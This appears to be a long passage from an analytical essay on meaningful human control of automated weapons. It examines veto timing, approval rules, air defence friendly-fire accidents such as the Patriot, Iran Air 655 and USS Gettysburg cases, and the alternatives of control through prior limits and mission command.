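Time scores zero if an action becomes irreversible at the moment it becomes visible. A weapon with full marks on everything else would still score 0.90, above the threshold of 0.875 that Nayak and colleagues calculate for a target with an 85% chance of being civilian. Its stop button would work continuously, but nobody could see an action in time to stop it.

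Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and recognise that a total can conceal a failure. They give the example of a weapon that scores only 0.60 on override but 0.88 overall, so they require a separate check of each component. Under that check, the weapon in this example would need at least 0.85 on time, so a score of zero would fail.

Better displays or training can make up for missing time up to a point, because they shorten the check. If a new display halved the time of every check, the sailor facing eight tracks would have the same 12% chance of finishing as a sailor facing four with the old display. But there is a limit to how short a check can get, because the supervisor must still see the track, understand it and act. For drivers, even the first conscious movement usually takes a second or more. Once checks cannot be shortened further, the only remedy is a longer window,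 for example from a longer-range radar.

The weakest-element argument applies only to elements that must all work for a single safeguard to succeed. Separate safeguards can compensate for one another. Suppose an exclusion zone keeps away 90% of the airliners that might otherwise fly into danger, and the veto saves 6% of the rest. Together they protect 90.6%, and the veto contributes only 0.6 percentage points of that. Boulanin and colleagues make a similar distinction, holding that effective supervision requires both constant situation awareness and time to intervene, but treating supervision as one of several kinds of control measure. A weak veto may therefore be tolerable when other protections are strong, though it would be wrong to count the veto itself as a strong protection.

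### Approval at machine speed

If a veto gives the supervisor so little control, the system could instead require approval for every shot. The supervisor would then have to either let missiles through or approve shots without examining them, as happens when engagements queue up.

Under the same assumptions, a sailor who faces four missiles and approves each shot only after completing a check will finish about one check in time at best, and the other three missiles will reach the ship.

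*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* simulates a rule against late approval. The system sends a drone to intercept an intruder only if it has a threat confirmation and a human authorisation for that target, both valid at the same time. A confirmation expires after 10 seconds unless the sensors renew it. Borghoff and colleagues found that the mission always went ahead when approval came up to 10 seconds late, and never when it came 20 seconds late.

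The designers chose the expiry time, so the experiment does not show a natural limit. They had a good reason, since an approval based on old evidence might send the drone after something that had changed course or turned out to be harmless. Still, a person who deliberates for 20 seconds has in effect decided not to defend the site.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites disputed reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza as a failure of oversight. If the reports are right, the military chose that pace, whereas a ship under attack has only the time the missile takes to arrive.

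*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the general form of this dilemma. Designers can slow an autonomous system enough for people to supervise it, but the system then loses some of the value that justified automating it. A close-in defence system would lose nearly all of that value. The dilemma is weaker for a long-range interceptor, which a captain can launch while the missile is still a minute away, and it hardly arises for slow drones.

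Crews can also use different rules for different threats. The American Aegis system, which controls a warship's air defences, has four levels of autonomy. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, explains that a commander can choose among them according to the type of threat and the ship's location. The system might then need approval to fire on slow aircraft but not on fast missiles. This lets people deliberate during an attack if there is time, and otherwise has them decide beforehand.

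### When a person makes the result worse

The philosopher Davidovic has a stronger objection to human control at these speeds. Whether a weapon works better with a person in the loop is a factual question, and ship defences in automatic mode may not work better with one. If they don't, safety cannot be the reason for keeping the person there.

A supervisor may also veto a correct engagement, a harm that the model above leaves out. Suppose that in wartime a gun selects 1,000 tracks, of which 995 are missiles and 5 are something else. With four tracks arriving at once, the supervisor catches 6% of the mistakes, or 0.3 of the 5. If the supervisor also wrongly vetoes 1% of the missiles, about 10 get through, which is around 30 for every mistaken attack prevented. With one track at a time, the ratio is still about 4 to 1.

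The balance can reverse in peacetime. If 900 of the 1,000 selected tracks were harmless, the same hurried supervisor would prevent 57 mistaken attacks and let through one missile. The case against human supervision therefore depends on the likely share of harmless tracks as well as on speed. It is strong for a warship under missile attack on an empty sea but weak for the same ship beside a busy air route, where the crew should not put the gun in automatic mode without a very good reason.

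Davidovic also suspects that much human control is an illusion even when operators have time to decide. Engineers test a weapon together with its operators, and when the operators reject correct recommendations, the engineers change the display or the training. Suppose operators in these tests keep distrusting a correct identification because something next to the target looks like a school bus but isn't one. If removing that detail from the screen makes them accept the recommendation, the weapon and its operators together become more accurate. But the engineers have achieved this by making agreement easier, so it is unclear how much control the operators still have.

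This second argument is a reason to design tests carefully, but it doesn't show that the operator is useless. A test could include cases where the object really is a school bus and measure how often operators stop the attack. If the engineers reward only agreement with correct recommendations, they will remove the operator's ability to catch the incorrect ones.

In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the British Parliament, Watts, a researcher who has studied air defence systems, reports that their operators have sometimes found it difficult to deliberate because of the speed, the complexity and the demands on them, and have sometimes lost situation awareness. These failures are a practical reason to doubt live supervision. They could justify either removing the ineffective supervisor or refusing to use the weapon wherever effective supervision is necessary. The choice depends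 on how often the machine is wrong in real conditions, which the record of accidents helps to establish.

A weapon could also have an automatic brake. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a projectile that aborts its attack when a child walks into the target building. A machine might be able to intervene in the last second, when no person could. Devitt thinks preventing such harm seems just, but asks whether the weapon would still be under meaningful human control. An automatic brake could serve the safety purpose of control better than a sailor's veto, but it would not put a moral agent in charge. Having a moral agent in charge matters mainly when the target may have people aboard.

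### What the graded view can answer

Defenders of the graded view can accept most of this and still think degrees are useful. In the model, the chance of a successful veto falls from 47% with one track to 26% with two. A navy needs to know about such differences when deciding how many ships to send or whether to buy a better radar.

The degree of human control also matters for slower targets. *Last line of defense*, published by the Phalanx's manufacturer, RTX, says the current gun has a camera and control stations that let operators identify targets by sight before engaging them. A boat travelling at 20 metres a second takes 200 seconds to close from five kilometres to one. A supervisor who can watch it on video for three minutes has far more control than one who sees only a moving dot. Slower targets are also the most likely to have people in them.

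A second defence is that a veto may be enough when the target is an object, such as a missile, shell or uncrewed aircraft. This is in line with Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive systems. Boulanin and colleagues note that a strict ethical requirement for human reasoning about every use of force would generally rule out autonomous weapons, except perhaps against uninhabited, purely military targets.

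This defence succeeds because the weapon's targets are missiles, although it seems to rely on the sailor's veto. When the veto has a 0.5% chance of preventing a mistake, removing the sailor would hardly change the risk. The defence also assumes that the system recognises missiles reliably, but the veto was there to catch its failures to do so. A state relying on this argument should therefore provide evidence of how rarely the system misidentifies aircraft, rather than point to the sailor.

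The best reply is that a scale can have a minimum. A rule could give no credit for a veto unless the supervisor has enough time to use it. Liang and colleagues propose something similar for cars, allowing the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They warn that designing for the average leaves slower people without enough time. They also find that too much time can make outcomes worse.

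Under the assumptions used here, a floor long enough to complete 80% of checks would be 13.3 seconds, and one long enough to complete 95% would be 21.5 seconds. A single missile leaves 15.7 seconds, which meets the first floor but not the second. Two missiles at once leave too little time for either. Both floors would therefore restrict some engagements, and choosing where to set the floor means deciding how many unfinished checks to tolerate. A ship's level of control also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires, so it cannot be a fixed property of the ship's gun.

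A floor on the time available for human intervention removes the objection that a useless veto still counts as a degree of control. It also prevents high scores on other factors from hiding a lack of time. It does not solve the dilemma about approval, but it makes the dilemma explicit. If a defence falls below the floor, a state must either give it up or justify it without relying on live supervision.

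### One missile, one salvo or one watch

A minimum time for the supervisor cannot settle whether that time should cover one engagement, a salvo or the whole period of operation. In the earlier example of four missiles, the sailor has 3.9 seconds per decision if each engagement counts separately, and 15.7 seconds if one decision covers the salvo. If the whole period of operation counts, the captain may have spent an hour that morning studying the area before ordering automatic mode. The same attack fails a 13.3-second minimum when measured per engagement and passes when measured the other two ways.

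Davidovic's argument supports the larger units. She sees no significant moral difference between picking out one human target and describing the targets within a box drawn on a map, provided the information is equally good and the system works equally well without someone confirming each target. Her example is an automated base defence that attacks people who match a description, such as wearing enemy uniform and carrying a rocket launcher towards the base.

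Choosing a larger unit gives more time for deliberation, but the information behind the decision is older by the time the engagement happens. Devitt points out that control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between the decision and its effects, and on what might change in that time. An archer can wait for a lull in the wind, but cannot adjust the arrow once it is in the air. A captain who gives an order at eight in the morning has more time to think than the sailor does at two in the afternoon, but cannot know what will happen in the six hours between.

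How much that matters depends on the target. "Anything approaching at 700 metres a second from the open sea" is likely to remain an adequate description of a missile all day, but a description of a fighter carrying a launcher can become inadequate in a moment if the fighter drops it and surrenders. Davidovic's argument is therefore persuasive for missile defence but much less so for weapons that attack people.

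*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the idea of control with that of command, which would fit the larger units better. Boulanin and colleagues resist going too far that way. They want people to exercise judgement over each specific attack, and hold that earlier human involvement cannot replace control measures at the point of use. But this again raises the question of when several strikes form one attack, which Roff and Moyes left open.

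Engineers at least have to decide what each authorisation covers. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, it covers one target and lasts 15 seconds. During that time the system may launch repeated missions against the target, as long as the sensors keep confirming the threat. This rule can be criticised because one approval can release several missions, but anyone assessing the system can see exactly what the person approved, which they could not learn from a bare claim that the weapon is "supervised".

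## What does the record of air defence systems show?

Air defence provides the best real-world evidence about supervising automated weapons. Ships and missile batteries have combined automatic modes, short engagement windows and human supervisors since about 1980. At least 89 militaries use such systems (Bode and Watts, *Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021). Armed forces also investigate their worst accidents, so for a few engagements the public can learn what the machine showed, what the crew believed and how long they had.

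### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is the U.S. Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them by how they fly, and a small crew in a control van manages the launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes roughly match levels 3 and 4 on Sharkey's scale.

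John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot air defence system. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a missile defence system from the early 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly jets and airliners, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode.

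In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complex for people to manage each step. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war confident in the system. It then reduced the crews' training and gave the work to less experienced soldiers.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles. In the other two they destroyed a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

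The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Such a missile would threaten the battery itself, so the battery could fire in self-defence without seeking permission. The Patriot crew checked for a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio queries, and found none. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's IFF had failed.

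The crew therefore had two misleading pieces of evidence that seemed to agree. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was also broader than necessary. The British inquiry found that it covered the many types in use worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. A crew with a minute might have asked another unit whether a friendly aircraft was due, but ten seconds left time for little more than checking the IFF.

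More time might not have helped, because the crew had little reason to doubt the system. According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that the Patriot misclassified targets, but operator training did not cover this. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

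After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until someone made them ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order led directly to a launch. The interceptor switched on its seeker to find the missile, but detected the F/A-18 instead.

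An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight.

On paper, the standby rule had increased human control because it required a human action before every launch, much like approval at level 3. But the officer took that action without realising that it would cause the launch. An approval step adds control only if the person taking it knows what they are approving.

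The two accidents made up 18% of the engagements, a rate the Army called unacceptable. But 11 engagements are too few to predict the rate in another war with much confidence. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 at the defended areas instead of nine, and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2%. A better measure of the danger to pilots would be the number of aircraft lost per flight through airspace that Patriots were defending.

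Counting engagements also leaves out near misses. In one, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another U.S. fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The accidents did not surprise Hawley, who had warned in a 1992 paper of the problems that automation would cause in air defence. An Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

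He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated". The designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the crew, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Training then concentrated on routine drills, which do not teach crews to recognise the unusual situations where a supervisor is most useful. Unless crews know how the software classifies objects, what it tends to confuse, and where to look for contrary evidence, they can only accept the system's classifications.

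Hawley calls both the software and drill-trained crews "brittle", meaning that they cope badly with cases outside the routine. Together they are therefore less reliable than one would calculate from their separate error rates. Suppose a machine misclassifies 1% of tracks and its crew catches 90% of mistakes in training exercises. If the machine's real mistakes are mostly strange cases that the exercises left out, the crew may catch few of them, and the share of tracks that end in a mistaken attack could be close to 1% instead of the expected 0.1%.

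This diagnosis fits the graded view of control, because the same Patriot in the same mode can be at level 4 with an expert crew and, in effect, at level 5 with a novice one. But Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, and he considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, better training would raise the level of control only to a limited extent.

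### What the Army changed

The quickest remedy was to take the decision away from the crews. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before units can get permission, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

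The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended moving the Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach, with training that included confusing situations and surprises. SpaceNews reported that the board also blamed poor combat identification systems and the difficulty of combining the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. More human involvement would not by itself have fixed either problem.

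The Army added oversight to the firing decision and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. It also tested a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, because it no longer thought two people in a van could run an engagement. But Hawley found in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

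In a 2006 test of new software and the new command post, simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The test could not show whether the new arrangement was at fault, because the crews had again arrived without enough training. More than a decade later, similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

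Hawley thinks a high degree of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where operators who distrust the system and intervene too much could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

### Aegis and Iran Air 655

The Army modelled its new command post on the combat information centre of the Navy's Aegis cruisers, where a larger team helps the captain decide. Aegis commanders can also choose among the four levels of autonomy that Davidovic described. The Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

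Aegis therefore seems to allow better human control, but the worst accident in its history happened while people were making the decisions. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's crew took it for an F-14 fighter coming to join the battle. They radioed warnings and treated silence as a sign of hostility, though the pilot was probably not listening to the channels they used. Captain Rogers decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

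Rogers believed the airliner was descending towards the ship, but Aegis correctly showed it climbing. Bode and Watts trace the mistake partly to the way the system displayed information. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a U.S. Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know this. A senior officer could have checked the altitude on the display but did not.

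The frigate USS Sides received the same radar data but did not have Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter, and his crew identified its civilian signal at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Vincennes was in a gun battle, but it shows that a person could have reached the right decision from the available data.

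The Pentagon's investigation called four minutes "an extremely short decision window". That is still far longer than the seconds available against a supersonic missile, so a minimum decision time of, say, 20 seconds would not have prevented this attack. The crew had time to look at a display that contradicted them, but they lacked an accurate understanding of the situation.

An automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the Navy relied on human judgement. "Human error" is also an incomplete explanation. The Navy spent seven years on research that led to changes in the displays, which suggests that it also saw a problem in the design.

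Holding fire can be a mistake too. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi jet that his crew had been watching for an hour. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire, and the Vincennes was operating under those looser rules.

### Tehran, the Red Sea and Kuwait

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 air defence system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops hours earlier and expected retaliation. An Iranian commander said the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles and mistook the airliner for one. The operator could not get through to request authorisation, had about ten seconds to decide, and fired.

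This account deserves some caution because it comes from officials who at first denied that a missile hit the aircraft. It is also unclear which mode the system was in. Bode and Watts think manual mode is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, the case is evidence about hurried human judgement rather than automatic firing. It also shows the weakness of an approval rule that the weapon does not enforce. The operator in Tehran could fire without approval, whereas Borghoff and colleagues' simulation prevented a launch when approval was missing.

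The most detailed recent case involves another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg. On the night of 21 December 2024 it shot down an F/A-18 from the American carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both men in the first jet ejected and survived. The crew had mistaken the returning aircraft for Houthi anti-ship missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

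The ship's IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks. People on watch still believed both were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the system had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

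The Navy's investigation held the captain responsible. It found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, but also that he had low situation awareness and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Its full combat information centre, which the Army had hoped to imitate, did not prevent the error.

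The attempt to stop the attack also failed. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. By then, the order could have prevented a further attack, but it was far too late to save the second jet.

The Gettysburg case shows how faulty data can mislead a crew that has trained too little with the ships and aircraft around it. It is less informative about automation or decision time, since neither TWZ nor the Navy's summary specifies the Aegis mode or how long the captain had. The software was partly at fault. The Navy found the IFF problem on other Aegis ships too, and has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the system.

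The United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, though all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, so the incident at first looked like another failure of ground-based air defence. Suspicion soon fell on a Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, describes the report that a single Kuwaiti jet shot down all three as uncorroborated.

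If a fighter pilot was responsible, the incident shows that people misidentify aircraft without automated air defence, and is not evidence against such systems. Another example came on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that the military preliminarily blamed another U.S. aircraft.

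The table compares the five cases that involved ships or ground-based systems.

| Aircraft | Mistaken for | Time to decide | What led to the launch | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Fighter jet | About four minutes | The captain's decision | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | About a minute, or under ten seconds | The crew's trust in the classification | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Unclear | An order to ready the launchers in automatic mode | 1 |
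| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Cruise missile | About ten seconds | The operator's decision, if in manual mode | 176 |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Anti-ship missile | Unclear | The captain's decision | 0 |

The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the only clear case of a machine firing when nobody intended it to. In most of the other cases, a person apparently decided to fire based on a mistaken understanding of the situation, so a rule that merely required human approval would have changed little. Better identification, and crews who knew when to doubt it, might have prevented several of these attacks.

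### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that such accidents are symptoms of a wider change. They catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states: 11 short-range systems such as the Phalanx, 11 that defend larger areas, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded the automated functions, how upgrades had changed them and, where possible, how fast the system responds and how many targets it can handle. They then studied the accidents involving Aegis, the Patriot, the Tor-M1 and the Russian-made Buk, which destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.

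Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had given more of the work to machines. Several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper, reportedly need only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The Russian S-400 needs nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time. They conclude that operators now have a minimal but "impossibly complex" role, because they have little to do until they must suddenly correct a machine they may not understand.

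Response time is an imperfect measure of lost control because it describes how fast a machine can act rather than how long a person has to decide. If a threat is 60 seconds away, a system that needs six seconds to respond leaves more time for a human decision than one that needs 20, provided it waits for that decision. The number of targets is a better warning sign, because a person can't pay attention to more targets just because the machine can handle more.

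Bode and Watts acknowledge that the catalogue is also limited by its reliance on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and that armed forces rarely disclose their rules for using automatic modes. The catalogue therefore shows what these systems can do more reliably than how crews use them.

Their boldest claim is that decades of such practice have created an unspoken norm by which states accept a supervisor with a few seconds and little understanding as a form of human control, even while diplomats debate a stricter standard. Hawley's experience supports this. American rules required "positive human control" of these systems, but nobody clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body" at the console.

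Bode and Watts quote a 2014 British statement in the House of Lords that a human must authorise the release of weapons even for the Phalanx. A human does authorise each engagement in manual mode, but in automatic mode the statement is true only if "authorise" can mean switching the gun on.

The reaction to the Patriot accidents, however, suggests that the institutions involved did not regard weak supervision as normal. The Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire, and the Pentagon's advisers asked for more human involvement. But they acted only after people had died, and Hawley found that many of the underlying problems persisted. The evidence suggests that armed forces tolerate weak control until it fails, but not that they consider it appropriate.

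In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that Iron Dome and the Phalanx seemed to be within the bounds of meaningful human control, because they operate within tight limits, target munitions and allow a human override. Bode and Watts reply that the override is often worth little. They would require operators to understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choice of target. The officer who readied the launchers in 2003 would have failed the first requirement, and the captain of the Gettysburg would have failed the second.

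### Successes and missing cases

The record also includes successful defences. Fox News reported that the Defense Science Board called the Patriot a "substantial success" in 2003. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. By the time of the Gettysburg accident, Houthi forces had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times in a little over a year, and more than 30 warships took part in the wider campaign. Without a high degree of automation, some of those attacks might have killed far more people than the accidents did.

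Official figures for the 1991 Gulf War credited Patriots with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation put the overall figure below 9%. The official figures were higher partly because they counted interceptors that exploded near a Scud without destroying it. These inflated figures contributed to the Army's confidence in automatic mode, which led it to cut training.

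Studying only failures creates a different problem. Poor training appears in most accident reports, but it may be just as common among crews that never had an accident, which the reports don't cover. Suppose 80% of accidents involve poorly trained crews. If 80% of all crews are poorly trained, training makes no difference to the risk. If only 20% are, a poorly trained crew is 16 times as likely to have an accident as a well-trained one.

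Successful vetoes also leave few traces. If a sailor stops a gun from firing at an airliner, the airliner lands and there may be no public inquiry. The decision by the captain of the Sides is well known only because another ship fired. The record may therefore understate how useful human supervisors are and omit near misses that would count against the machines.

Tests avoid part of this problem because evaluators choose the scenarios before they know the outcome. The mistakes in the 2006 Patriot test are therefore more informative than another accident report would be, even though its crews were poorly prepared. Regularly testing well-trained and poorly trained crews, with and without a veto, would show how much the crews affect the outcome.

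Defenders of these systems also argue that they are anti-materiel weapons, aimed at missiles and drones rather than people. This is a good reason to accept less supervision, but the restriction on targets would not have protected most of the aircraft in the table. In four of the five cases, the crew or the system misidentified the aircraft as a missile. The restriction depends on how a target is classified, so a false classification makes an aircraft with people on board a permitted target. The restriction protects people much more reliably where commanders have also kept friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area before switching the system on.

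## Can limits set before activation replace a decision during the engagement?

Before switching a weapon on, people can restrict its target type, area, duration or number of engagements, or clear the sky of friendly and civilian aircraft. They can set these prior limits without hurry, sometimes days before an attack. If they set them well, perhaps nobody needs to make a decision once a missile is seconds away.

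### Control by planning

Commanders already control many weapons through limits set before activation. Nobody can call back an artillery shell or most missiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch government's advisers on foreign affairs and international law, points out that people have fought without perfect, up-to-the-second knowledge of their targets since the invention of the catapult. Only modern weapons let anyone redirect or abort a projectile in flight.

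Even a pilot who releases a bomb may add little to the plan. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) retells a case from the targeting researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a jet attacks a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast. The pilot flies within range of the compound, and the onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot agrees, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates using satellite guidance.

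The pilot is in the loop but cannot see the compound, check whether civilians have arrived, or judge the damage afterwards. Umbrello concludes that the pilot's control is not meaningful, and that we should look for control in the organisation that chose and checked the target. If this strike is acceptable, acceptable control can come almost entirely from planning.

This argument is strong when the target is like the compound, which is fixed and which planners examined individually. Umbrello notes that briefings are less detailed for "dynamic" targets, which forces find during the mission. Planning therefore provides less control over these targets, the kind a searching weapon is built to find.

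### The wider loop

The Dutch advisers defined an autonomous weapon as one whose attack nobody can stop after launch, so they could not rely on a veto. Instead, they distinguished two loops. In the narrow loop, the weapon selects and engages a particular target. The wider loop is the whole process in which armed forces set objectives, choose targets and weapons, consider the danger to civilians, and assess the results.

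One argument holds that a weapon searching for tanks makes no decisions because it only applies rules that people wrote to the signals its sensors pick up, within an area and a period that people chose. On this view, a person still decides to use force, but does so when activating the weapon rather than just before the shot. The commander who activates it must know how likely it is to misread those signals and what false targets its rules would let through. A commander who uses the weapon somewhere unsuitable is accountable for the consequences.

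The Dutch government adopted this view in March 2016. The GreenLeft party objected in parliament that control in the wider loop was not enough and that the government should insist on at least a person on the loop. The government replied that autonomous weapons, if used responsibly, are under meaningful human control, and that it rejected only "fully autonomous" weapons, which lack such control.

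That distinction has proved hard to draw. The advisers' later update, *The importance of regulation and investment*, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for human control at every stage from design and procurement to use. It described the banned weapons as ones that learn their own rules and attack without human involvement or any possibility of intervention. It is unclear whether the ban would cover the Harpy, which follows fixed rules but which, by the advisers' earlier account, nobody can stop.

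Others also look beyond the final seconds. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that what matters is how far people retain control over a process, not where they stand in relation to one decision. Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argues that meaningful human control was always about rules and processes that people create and govern, although she finds talk of a "wider loop" muddled.

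The wider loop describes well where people influence an attack, but every weapon has one, and Article 36 had asked for more than a wider loop. The Dutch advisers partly answer this by treating control as a matter of degree. They expect control to be greater when a weapon has a narrow task, predictable surroundings, a short deployment and little ability to move.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would drop the word "control", which they define in *Meaningful Human Command* as direct oversight with the power to intervene. They argue that war makes this impractical, because an enemy can jam the link between supervisor and machine, and waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed. Armies face the same problem with human subordinates who are out of contact, and many solve it through mission command. The commander explains the mission's purpose, the result wanted and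 the risks allowed, and the subordinate works out how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat machines similarly, with responsibility still running through the chain of command.

Their example is a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, prioritizes concealment over speed, and instructs the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway along it.

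Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's purpose when the details of the order no longer fitted. That seems right for an ambulance. But a weapon might be ordered to stay inside a ten-kilometre box and lose contact while following a tank towards a village just outside. If it may cross the boundary because its mission was to destroy tanks, the boundary was only advice. Prior limits can replace a later human decision only if the machine has to obey them.

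Commanders also give human subordinates this freedom because the trust is mutual. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot return trust, but think well-founded confidence in its behaviour may be enough. That confidence has to come from testing and joint training. The vehicle in the story had months of both, but it is fictional.

### Directives written in advance

Devitt (2023) had earlier used "meaningful human command" for a stricter arrangement. She argues that people cannot speed up careful moral reasoning to match a weapon, so commanders should do it beforehand. They would rehearse in simulations that slow down systems too fast to follow, such as cyber defences, and speed up systems too slow to hold attention, such as undersea patrols. They would then write and sign an "advance control directive", with advice from lawyers, engineers and other experts.

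The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. Once out of contact, the weapon would compare what it senses with the situations in the directive, take only authorised actions and keep a record. Investigators could later check that record against the directive the commander had signed.

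Devitt models these limits on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. A patient's consent counts for little if doctors withheld important facts. Likewise, a commander who signs off on the limits after a partial briefing cannot be fully responsible for what follows.

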